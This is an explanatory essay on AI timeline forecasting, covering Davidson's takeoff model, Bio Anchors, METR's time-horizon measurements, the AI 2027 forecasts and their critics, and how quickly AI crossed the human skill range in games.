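Comparisons between brains mostly suggest a small gap in training compute between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. Humans have roughly three times as many synapses as chimpanzees, and Davidson allows another factor of three for better "software". If chimpanzees can do less than 20% of cognitive tasks and humans can do all of them, a brain about ten times as powerful is enough to cross the gap. A larger AI model also needs proportionally more training data, so a tenfold increase in size takes a hundredfold increase in training compute, or two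 orders of magnitude. Using the computation in a lifetime of learning instead gives a gap of one order of magnitude. But Davidson also thought it "not crazy" that rats could do 20% of cognitive tasks if someone had bred them for it, and a comparison with rats gives a gap of four to six orders of magnitude.

He also estimated the gap from differences among people. Studies suggest that a 10% larger brain might add about 4.5 IQ points. Twenty-four such increases would make a brain ten times as large and add about 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. This again gives a gap of two orders of magnitude, or as little as 0.5 with a narrower IQ range and the lifetime-learning assumption. The calculation, which Davidson calls a heroic extrapolation, extends a correlation far beyond the data behind it, since no healthy adult's brain is ten times the size of another's.

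The board game Go gives another measure of the human range. The best player is about 2,800 points above an intermediate amateur on the Elo scale, which rates players from their results. Each doubling of training compute raised the rating of DeepMind's program AlphaGo by 300 to 700 points, so covering the range takes four to nine doublings, or one to three orders of magnitude. Because the milestone concerns paid work, the range can instead start just below professional level, which lowers the estimate to 0.5 to 1.5 orders of magnitude.

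Language models suggest a larger gap. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 2.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-2. Davidson guessed that AI would need two more improvements of that size to go from performing 20% of language tasks to performing all of them. That makes five orders of magnitude, or four with more efficient ways of scaling up. He also used Lukas Finnveden's extrapolations of GPT models' performance on a set of benchmarks, in which passing 90% on the hardest benchmark would take four to five orders of magnitude more compute than on the easiest.

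Evidence from AI in other domains suggests the gap could be even wider. DeepMind's StarCraft player AlphaStar was about as large as the first GPT model but took four orders of magnitude more compute to train. If AI can do some jobs after language training alone, while others require training like AlphaStar's, this difference might add to the spread among language tasks. A longer training horizon for the hardest jobs would also widen the gap.

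The main argument for a smaller gap is that firms find it hard to automate part of a job. Davidson imagines 100 basic tasks, of which each job requires 90, and supposes that a firm cannot use AI in a job until AI can do 80 of those 90. In that case, AI could do almost every basic task before it had much effect on any job, and soon afterwards it could do most jobs completely.

The table shows how long takeoff would last under each comparison if effective compute grew by half an order of magnitude a year, which is Davidson's rough average for growth from human investment alone.

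| Comparison | Gap in orders of magnitude | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Brain size and IQ | 0.5 to 2 | 1 to 4 years |
| Chimpanzee and human brains | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 years |
| Go, from amateur to champion | 1 to 3 | 2 to 6 years |
| GPT-2 to GPT-3, twice over | 4 to 5 | 8 to 10 years |
| Easiest to hardest language benchmark | 4 to 5 | 8 to 10 years |
| Rat and human brains | 4 to 6 | 8 to 12 years |
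| Training horizon, one second to one year | 7.5 | 15 years |
| Ceiling from the training requirement | 9 | 18 years |
| **Davidson's small, middle and large gaps** | **1, 4 and 8** | **2, 8 and 16 years** |

A small gap would close faster than this, because a company can cover the first order of magnitude by using a larger share of the world's chips. Davidson expects a gap of two orders of magnitude to take two or three years instead of four. The growth rate matters as much as the gap. Epoch AI has since measured growth of about one order of magnitude a year. At that pace, the small, middle and large gaps would take about one, four and eight years to close, even without further acceleration.

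In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's draft objected to how he combined the evidence. Comparisons between brains treat ability as a single scale, but AI can be superhuman at one task and useless at another. A calculator can instantly multiply seven-digit numbers, which someone with an IQ of 45 can't do in their head. The reviewer argued that such comparisons therefore give only a minimum for the gap. If one surveyor shows that a tower is at least 10 metres tall and another that it is at least 50, the tower is at least 50 metres tall, so the largest minimum should be used rather than the average.

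The reviewer also doubted that Go was relevant at all, because AI had crossed the whole human range in some fields before entering it in others. The width of the range in one field is therefore poor evidence about the distance between fields. The reviewer found the language benchmarks more persuasive and thought that adding AlphaStar's four orders of magnitude could bring the gap above eight.

The point about averaging seems right, and Davidson acknowledges that several of his comparisons underestimate the gap. But the difficulty of automating part of a job still lowers the estimate, so the largest minimum is not necessarily the best guess. The reviewer also thought there was a good chance that some new algorithmic trick would make takeoff much faster and sooner than Davidson's model allowed, and did not expect a slow takeoff overall.

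### How the dates moved

Davidson's original model gave 2044 with his best guesses and a median of 2043 in his simulations, while *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives 2040 for his chosen parameters. A likely reason for the earlier date is an option that lets developers compensate for a smaller training run by giving the AI more time to think. Davidson found that including this option brought the date forward by about five years.

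Newer data moved the forecast much further. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that the updated model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander reports that John Crox re-ran the model in 2025 with Epoch AI's figures and got 2030.

Epoch AI's model, GATE, gives 2034 with its median parameters. It sets the training requirement with the same method as Bio Anchors, and like Davidson's model it includes a gap between 20% and full automation and a feedback loop through research. It differs mainly in how it handles investment. Davidson chose growth rates for spending before and after wake-up, assumptions he calls "hacky". GATE calculates investment by trading off the future returns from more computing power and research against consumption today, with extra costs for expanding quickly. This reduces the need for wartime precedents but requires assuming that investors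 judge those returns well.

Most of the error in the older forecasts came from algorithmic progress. According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson were close on how much companies would spend and how fast chips would get cheaper. But they expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. He says that they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, whereas it grew 10.7-fold. (Davidson's account of Cotra's forecast implies an even lower figure, about 2.3-fold.)

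Cotra based her estimate of how fast compute requirements fall mainly on image recognition. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown retrained six models from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress toward transformative AI, with a halving every two to three years, because researchers could not directly optimize for something nobody had yet built. She wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

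Without that adjustment, she would have expected algorithms to become about 1.7 times as efficient each year instead of 1.3. The actual figure was about three, so her caution explains roughly 30% of the error in the growth rate, and the choice of image recognition the rest.

Davidson's reviewer had described a mechanism that could cause such an error. When language researchers replaced an older network design, the LSTM, with the transformer, the gain in efficiency increased with the size of the training run. If that trend held from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ FLOP, the change would be worth about 150 times more than it seemed at the smaller scale. A benchmark from 2012 would miss most of such a gain.

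Besides using faster growth, Crox's re-run lowered the training requirement, because AI could already do roughly 1% to 10% of AI research tasks. His date of 2030 therefore depends less on the brain and more on what AI had already achieved than Davidson's did.

Whether Bio Anchors succeeded depends on its purpose. Karnofsky's *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defended it as a way to set limits on the date, though he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard. But Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance of a date as early as the median that Alexander considered current in February 2026, so it did poorly as a limit on the early side. Yudkowsky expected earlier dates and had objected that a new approach to AI would make Cotra's calculations irrelevant, much as people could build an airplane in 1920 but not in 1900. He was right about the earlier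 dates, but in Alexander's view no such approach had appeared by early 2026, and progress had come mostly from the scaling that Cotra described.

### Objections to the structure

In Davidson's model, if the compute needed to train AI that can do all tasks stays fixed, a wider gap between that requirement and the one for 20% of tasks makes takeoff slower but, counterintuitively, brings full automation sooner. With a wider gap, AI can do 20% of tasks with less compute, so it begins to attract investment and speed up research earlier.

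A stranger result comes from the way the model fills in the other thresholds. Suppose a forecaster decides that the hardest tasks need 10³⁹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶ but does not change the requirement for 20% of tasks. The model's code then changes the requirements for the easiest tasks too:

| Share of tasks | Power of ten, original estimate | Power of ten, harder final tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36 | 39 |
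| 50% | 33.7 | 35 |
| 20% | 32 | 32 |
| 10% | 31.1 | 30.5 |
| 5% | 30.6 | 29.5 |

Assuming that the hardest tasks are harder has therefore made the easiest ones about ten times easier, and wake-up comes about two and a half years earlier. The critic who found this rewrote the code so that the lower thresholds depended only on the 20% mark, and takeoff in the example then lasted 11 years instead of 8.6. Davidson replied that if tasks bunch together above 20%, they probably bunch together below it as well. This is a reasonable guess about how difficulty varies across tasks, but it is an extra assumption unrelated to the brain.

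The critic's broader complaint concerned the lessons Davidson drew from the model. In his 2023 post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson wrote that he found it hard to get a takeoff longer than ten years unless full automation would have taken at least 10³⁸ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. But a model can only produce the kinds of delay its author included. If AI did the easy tasks and then ran short of good data for the rest, investors might pull back, and takeoff could last decades even with a low compute requirement. Davidson lists data among the inputs he left out, so he would presumably accept that this is possible, though he and the critic disagree about how likely it is.

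Others have argued for later dates than the forecasting model's. One review warned that AI-generated text would degrade training data, that AI systems like those of 2020 could not reason abstractly, and that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would delay chip production by 20 months. It also proposed a much larger penalty for duplicated effort when more researchers work at once, which moved the model's best-guess date from 2040 to 2045.

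Commenters replied that the larger penalty added only two or three years under other reasonable settings. They also argued that AI that writes code speeds up each researcher without adding people who might duplicate one another's work. The objection about reasoning is now much weaker, since by early 2026 AI could do many tasks that take people hours. A war over Taiwan remains a real risk that a model of compute, software and spending leaves out.

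### Whether anyone could observe the 20% mark

The reviewer asked Davidson to test the model, for example by starting it in 2012 and comparing its output with what happened over the next ten years. Growth in compute is easy to check, which is how forecasters found the error in algorithmic progress. The gap is much harder to check, because that requires knowing when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks.

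To locate the 20% mark, researchers would need to list the tasks in the whole economy, weight each by what people earn from it, and test AI on each one. They would also have to judge whether firms could profitably reorganize around the AI within a year, which they could not observe unless firms tried. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson admits that nobody can straightforwardly measure these quantities today, and that they may be "made-up concepts" from a growth model.

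He used sales as a rough proxy for the share of cognitive work AI could automate. Automating 1% of that work would be worth about $500 billion a year, and in 2023 estimates of the AI market ran from $10 billion to $100 billion, so he concluded that AI could automate less than 1%. By the same method, the leading AI companies' revenue of $20 billion in late 2025 would correspond to 0.04%. Yet Crox's estimate for AI research that year was 1% to 10%. AI research may be unusually easy to automate, but sales are also a poor guide to a milestone that depends on what AI could do, because they reflect only what customers have adopted and the price they pay.

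The length of takeoff also depends on which year's weights the model uses. Davidson suggests that machines may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, when most people worked in agriculture. Takeoff may last three years with weights from 2020, but with weights from 1700, the economy passed the 20% mark long ago and takeoff has already lasted for generations. The reviewer suggested re-running the model with weights from 2000 or 2010 to see how much the choice matters.

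Economic growth is easier to observe, though it may lag far behind what AI can do. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

The AI Futures Project still uses effective compute in its forecasts, but it no longer uses the brain to estimate how much human-level AI requires. Its forecasters argue that by 2025 AI's benchmark results were better evidence, and they now estimate the requirement by extrapolating the length of coding tasks that AI can complete.

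## Forecasts that extend the length of tasks AI can do

Researchers can measure the length of tasks that each new model completes, but they can't check a brain-based estimate of the computation that human-level AI needs until such an AI exists. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, METR's time-horizon measurements are the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI, though benchmark trends sometimes break and tests only approximate real work.

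Task length has no upper limit, whereas an ordinary test score stops at 100%, and AI now approaches the top of most new tests quickly. Measuring tasks by how long they take people also puts very different systems on one scale, from a 2019 model that manages two-second tasks to one that does a day's work. Forecasters who use this measure still compare AI with people, but they count people's working hours instead of their brains' operations.

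### How METR measures time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks. Of these, 66 take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 are software tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours. One of them, a nine-minute task, is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. The last seven are machine-learning research tasks that take eight hours each. A program scores every task.

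METR had skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, with more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, so a task completed once in one hour and once in four hours has a length of two hours. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no human timings.

Each AI then attempts each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues fit a curve that gives the chance of success on a task of length *t* as 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β). The AI's 50% time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which this chance is one half, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. They found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the factor is five, β is about 0.86, and an AI with a two-hour 50% horizon has an 80% chance on a 24-minute task and a 20% chance on a ten-hour one.

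The horizon describes the difficulty of a task, and the AI itself usually works several times faster than a person. The horizon is also an average over very different tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks rather than one long task, since many people could do them at once.

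### How fast the horizon grows

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3 had reached 110 minutes by April 2025. That is a 3,300-fold increase, or nearly twelve doublings in about six years. Kwa and colleagues fitted a trend with a doubling time of 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days), but o3 was well above it.

Later models continued the faster pace without any large jump. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year, compared with 185 days in 2024. He had seen reasonable arguments that companies' great expansion of reinforcement learning might raise horizons to eight hours by August, but GPT-5 reached little more than two.

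When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, it increased their number to 228 and more than doubled the number that take eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. The revision also changed the trend:

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (original estimates for the oldest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
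| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. Revising the test therefore shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, even though the AI models were almost the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

The choice of which years' trend to extend matters more. On the revised tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes when Anthropic released it in November 2025. A work-month is 167 hours, about 31 times as long, so the horizon must double five more times to reach it. That would happen in July 2028 if the horizon doubles every 196 days, in September 2027 if it doubles every 131 days, and in February 2027 if it doubles every 89 days. Kwa and colleagues had forecast a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

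*METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January revision, estimates that the length of tasks AI can do has recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing budgets.

The measurements since then are less certain. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* gives a longest horizon of 12 hours, close to the maximum that METR's tasks could measure. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update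 adds much longer tasks and finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

An indirect estimate suggests very fast growth. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses a conversion from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, to METR's scale. The conversion gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best AI on 1 September 2026. If the 50% horizon is still four to six times as long, it was between 107 and 160 hours, or nearly a work-month. Naam argues that this figure badly overstates what AI can do in practice.

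METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it often comes from only a few attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could still all be too high or all be too low by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings. At four months per doubling, that error would move a forecast by about five months.

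The doubling time could still be biased. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short relative to the easy ones. AI's horizon would then have grown faster than METR reports if it were measured by how long an average professional takes. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

The other check concerns the assumption behind METR's curve that every tenfold increase in human time adds the same difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

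This could make growth look too fast in the period when AI crossed the easy stretch. METR's revised estimates rise from 3.6 minutes for the GPT-4 of November 2023 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling every 3.8 months. But they also doubled every 3.7 months over the next nine months, up to Opus 4.5, on the harder part of the scale. So the easy stretch may explain some of the speed-up in 2024, but it cannot explain the pace of 2025.

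### From a doubling time to a date

If the doubling time stays constant, the calculation is short:

time needed = doubling time × log₂(required horizon / current horizon)

The forecast depends on the logarithm of the required horizon, so errors in that horizon change the forecast fairly little. Raising the horizon from one work-month to 100 work-years multiplies it by 1,200 but adds only about 10 doublings, or 3.4 years at four months each. An error in the doubling time affects every doubling, so if each takes a month longer, a forecast that needs 16 doublings moves 16 months later.

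Lifland and Jurkovic used this formula in the first of their two methods for *AI 2027*. They began with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025. They chose a doubling time of 4.5 months as a compromise between seven months for the trend since 2019, 3.5 months for the trend since 2024, and 2.5 months on SWE-bench Verified, a separate test made from real software issues.

Lifland requires a horizon of ten years, though engineers rarely work on one task for that long. He thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six months on a company's real tasks, timed on the best engineers. He raised the requirement on METR's scale because METR's tasks are tidier than real ones and its professionals are slower than the best engineers. The increase from six months to ten years rests on his judgment and adds 4.3 doublings, or 19 months.

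The forecast also added about four months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about a month because companies have better models internally than they release. The simulation then sped up progress as AI began to help with research. Both forecasters' medians from this method were in 2027.

Their second method tries to list what the first leaves out. It starts when AI matches the best people on RE-Bench, the set of eight-hour research tasks that METR also uses, which their extrapolation put in 2026. It then adds the months of progress, at the pace of 2024, that AI would need to close each remaining gap:

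| Gap | Lifland | FutureSearch forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 months | 12.7 months |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or detailed instructions | 6 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 14.7 |
| **Sum of the medians** | **42.5** | **74.6** |

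FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied independent estimates. Its forecasters expected longer tasks to be less of an obstacle than Lifland did, but thought working without tests would take three times as long. Their median from this method was 2032, compared with Lifland's 2028. Most of the disagreement is about gaps for which there is much less data than for time horizon, as Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledge.

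The code for this method also contained an error. To calculate how much AI was speeding up research at an intermediate stage, the program interpolated total progress when it should have interpolated only the extra progress due to AI. If AI multiplies the pace of research by 1.1 now and by 8.5 at the end, the multiplier halfway should be 1.87, but the program used 3.06. Correcting the error moves the median by about nine months.

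The AI Futures Model of December 2025 accounts more carefully for why the horizon grows, by tying it to effective compute instead of the calendar. Its first stage, which ends with the Automated Coder, starts with METR's trend and a guess at the horizon needed to replace a company's coding staff. If effective compute grows tenfold a year while the horizon doubles every four months, each tenfold increase brings three doublings. If compute growth then slows to about threefold a year because chips or money run short, each doubling takes eight months.

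AI's contribution to research can speed up the trend. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that this contribution probably caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

In December 2025, the new model gave a median of 2032 for the superhuman coder, compared with 2027 or 2028 in the old one. The difference came mostly from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. With Lifland's parameters, the median for the coding milestone was late 2030, but he moved his own forecast to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. The group has since moved its dates earlier.

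### Whether each doubling gets easier

Both models allow superexponential growth even if AI doesn't help with research. One argument for this is that a person who can do a one-month project needs to learn little more to do a two-month project, whereas going from one-day to two-day tasks takes more new skill. If the same is true of AI, later doublings of task length need less progress than earlier ones, so they take less time if progress continues at a steady rate.

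The inference from people to AI is the weak step. Lifland and Jurkovic themselves thought it unclear, because AI had relied more on knowledge and less on general reasoning than people do when solving tasks. AI can learn from many worked examples of one-hour programming tasks but far fewer complete records of year-long projects, so an AI that depends on examples might find the later doublings harder.

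*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives a separate argument that AI's time horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. The argument is that AI will some day outperform people at tasks of every length, and its time horizon will then be infinite. Exponential growth can't produce this, because an exponential curve is finite on every date.

The second step needs a stronger premise than it appears to, because METR measures whether an AI succeeds, and people often fail too. In the original study, only 286 of 558 human attempts at the longer sets of tasks succeeded. An AI could beat people at every task length and still succeed at fewer than half of all ten-year projects, which would make its 50% horizon finite. The forecasters concede that the point is confusing and depends on how very long horizons are interpreted. Even if the argument is right, it doesn't show when the trend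 would bend upward, which might be long after AI has automated coding.

The third argument is that doubling times have already fallen. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a hyperbola, one kind of superexponential curve. Doubling times since then have been shorter, which fits a superexponential curve, but they may reflect only a temporary boost if Kokotajlo is right about reinforcement learning.

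Lifland gave superexponential growth a 45% chance, and Jurkovic gave it 40%. In their version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, so the horizon becomes infinite after ten times the length of the first doubling. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, which puts that point 45 months after March 2025, in December 2028.

The table applies this curve to the two forecasters' required horizons, leaving out the adjustments for cost, unreleased models and AI's help with research.

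| Required 80% horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 work-months (Jurkovic) | 10 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 work-years (Lifland) | 16.3 | April 2031 | April 2028 |

The disagreement about the required horizon shifts the forecast by 28 months if the doubling time is constant, but by only eight months on the superexponential curve, because the last six doublings happen so quickly. So a forecaster who accepts the superexponential curve hardly needs to decide how long a task AI must be able to do.

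A computational physicist who worked through the model's code in 2025 centered a long critique on this. The date at which the curve becomes infinite depends only on the first doubling time and the 10%, not on the starting or required horizon. When one reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds and re-ran the simulation, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still 2026, and the median was 2035. The change adds about 36 doublings, which would take more than 13 years at a constant pace but only eight months on this curve.

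The physicist accepted that a curve can be a useful approximation even if it eventually goes to infinity, but objected that the evidence didn't point to this particular curve. Endlessly many curves grow faster than an exponential, and the forecast treated the 10% figure as exactly known, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the model. That figure implies, for instance, that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks takes about 60% as long as going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. The physicist wanted some measurement of difficulty to support such a specific claim.

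Another objection concerned the delay between training a model and releasing it. Lifland and Jurkovic had suggested that this delay was getting shorter, and that this made superexponential growth more likely. But if GPT-4 was released seven months after training and later models one month after, their training dates are further apart than their release dates, so progress between them was slower than METR's graph suggests.

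Lifland checked the critique for factual errors and agreed to remove the argument about release delays. He disagreed with much of the rest. His revised model included uncertainty about the 10%, and his median from the time-horizon method moved from 2027 to 2029. A disclaimer added in December 2025 says that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment, and that this is justified because the evidence is too thin to settle the matter by extrapolation. The later model also lets users choose exponential or slower-than-exponential growth.

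That reply is a fair defence of making a forecast at all, but it concedes the physicist's main point. The shape of the curve is a judgment, and the dates depend heavily on it. In Lifland and Jurkovic's model, the superhuman coder arrives in January 2027 if growth is superexponential and in September 2028 if it is exponential. With Kokotajlo's parameters in the December 2025 model, the same choice moves the Automated Coder's arrival by about five years, much less than the 21-year range Kwa found for that model.

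Early results do little to show which curve is right, because the two start out almost the same. With the published starting values, the 80% horizon at the end of 2025 is 60 minutes on the exponential and 65 minutes on the superexponential. By the end of 2027, it is 40 hours on the exponential and about 1,500 hours on the superexponential. Both curves in the table predicted about 32 minutes for August 2025, so GPT-5, with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, was slightly behind each of them. A commenter replying to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, thought this result was strong evidence against superexponential growth, since a graph in *AI 2027* showed four hours by the end of 2025. The result does count against that graph, but it does little to distinguish between the two curves.

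### Whether the trend carries over to real work

A required horizon on METR's scale is useful only if METR's tasks resemble the work of an AI company. METR designed the tasks to be self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. Someone doing a similar task at work usually knows the codebase already, has talked to colleagues about it, and must satisfy a person rather than a program.

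How long a task takes depends heavily on how well the person doing it knows the code. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a few issues from METR's own software and found that they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. AI performed about as well as the contractors' times predicted, and worse than the maintainers' times predicted. A task that takes a newcomer two hours may therefore take an insider only 7 to 24 minutes. Measuring against insiders shortens the horizon by 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, which makes the forecast date 9 to 17 months later if each doubling takes four months.

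METR also rated tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the AI works. Among tasks of the same length, AI did worse on the messier ones, but its performance improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves. If that pattern holds for real work, messiness moves the forecast date back by a fixed amount without changing the doubling time. But a program could score even the tasks in the messier half. METR later scored AI's work as a whole instead of with automatic tests and found that performance dropped substantially.

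AI companies may also have trained on tasks much like METR's. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks were in the range of lengths that determined the leading models' horizons. Most were cybersecurity exercises and machine-learning engineering, areas where OpenAI had openly set out to improve its models. With so few tasks, one or two more successes raise the horizon noticeably. The larger task set of January 2026 reduced this problem but still overlaps with what companies train for. Epoch AI similarly cautions that the acceleration it found may not extend to tasks that are hard to check.

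Results from inside AI companies now allow a more direct comparison. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish real research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between March and October 2026, this rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

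Naam compares such results with the same models' time horizons, converted to METR's scale. At 80% success, the METR-based figures are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. Both ratios are a little over five doublings, a delay of about 21 months if each doubling takes four months. Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon is growing much more slowly than the forecasts assume, which would lengthen the delay every month.

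Whether the horizon is growing slowly appears to depend on the success rate. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's two bands of task length gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, close to the pace on METR's own tasks. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates rest on just two bands, and the 80% figures extend the curves to tasks shorter than either band.

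The likely reason is that length had become a poorer guide to which tasks AI fails. OpenAI estimated a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If an AI fails some tasks of every length, or can't do them without a decision from a person, its 80% horizon stays short however well it does on the others. The tasks it fails matter most for full automation of coding. On METR's tasks, the 80% horizon, which Lifland and Jurkovic's first method relies on, had doubled at almost the same rate as the 50% horizon.

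AI also fell below the human standard in other tests of real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none did them as well as Epoch AI requires of an employee. When METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. However, according to Newsroom America, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it.

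Measuring longer horizons is also becoming very time-consuming. METR (2026) noted in February that its original tasks had mostly taken contractors eight hours or less, and that it would have to build much longer ones. Of the 31 longest tasks in the January revision, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest. The human attempts in the original study took 2,529 hours in total, which is only enough time for 15 attempts at a task of one work-month. A single attempt at a task of Lifland's required length would take 20,000 hours.

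*BRIDGE* (2026) offers a way to avoid timing people on every new test. It infers the difficulty of tasks from which AI models can do them, then converts that difficulty into human time using tasks people have already been timed on. This should work well for tasks of familiar lengths. For a one-year task, though, the conversion requires an assumption about how quickly difficulty rises with length beyond anything people have been timed on, and the two sides in the superexponential dispute disagree about that.

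## How fast AI has crossed the human skill range in games and other fields

An AI that could do every coding task would still need someone to decide which experiments to run. To forecast what happens after AI automates coding, the AI Futures Project has to estimate how quickly AI's *research taste* will improve, meaning its skill at choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. There was no long record of AI's research taste to extrapolate, so the forecasters looked at fields where AI had already crossed the *human range*, the span of skill from an ordinary practitioner to the best one.

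### Crossing times

How long AI took to cross the human skill range depends on where the range begins and ends. A chess program at Los Alamos beat a beginner in 1956, on a small board without bishops, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion 41 years later, in 1997. A program called Belle had reached the rating of an American master by 1983, only 14 years before Deep Blue's win. People occasionally beat top programs under tournament conditions until 2005, so the crossing took 49 years if it is counted from 1956 to the last of those wins.

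In Go, the time AI took to cross the human range depends even more on the endpoints chosen. A program first beat a beginner in 1968, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 48 years later, in March 2016. But the best programs of 2012 played like strong amateurs, so AI went from strong amateur to champion in four years. AlphaGo beat the European champion, a professional, only five months before it beat Lee.

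It is hard to date when AI passed the best human draughts player. The program Chinook came second to Marion Tinsley in the 1990 American championship and never won a match against him. It took the world title in 1994 only because Tinsley withdrew through illness after six draws.

The human range for image recognition is based on two people. On ImageNet, a test with 1,000 categories of photograph, a researcher who practised carefully had an error rate of 5.1%, and a colleague who practised less had an error rate of 12%. The winning program in the ImageNet contest beat the colleague's score in late 2013, and another program beat the researcher's in early 2015.

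| Field | From a beginner or first full game | From near the top |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 41 years (1956 to 1997) | 14 years, from master |
| Draughts | 42 years (1952 to 1994) | 4 years, from national runner-up |
| Go | 48 years (1968 to 2016) | 4 years, from strong amateur |
| ImageNet photographs | A little over a year (2013 to 2015) | (only two people tested) |

A forecaster can quote the middle column to support a slow takeoff or the last column to support a fast one. The last column is probably more useful for modeling AI research, because the range in that field starts at the median researcher in a leading AI company, who is much more like a chess master than a beginner.

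### From crossing times to a slope

The number of years AI takes to cross the human skill range in one field is a poor guide to how long it will take in another, because computing power and research effort grew at different rates in each. The model therefore uses a slope, which is the number of standard deviations (SDs) AI moves up the human distribution of research taste for a given increase in effective compute. If skill follows a bell curve, someone one SD above the median is better than 84% of the field, and someone 3.1 SDs above it is better than 99.9%.

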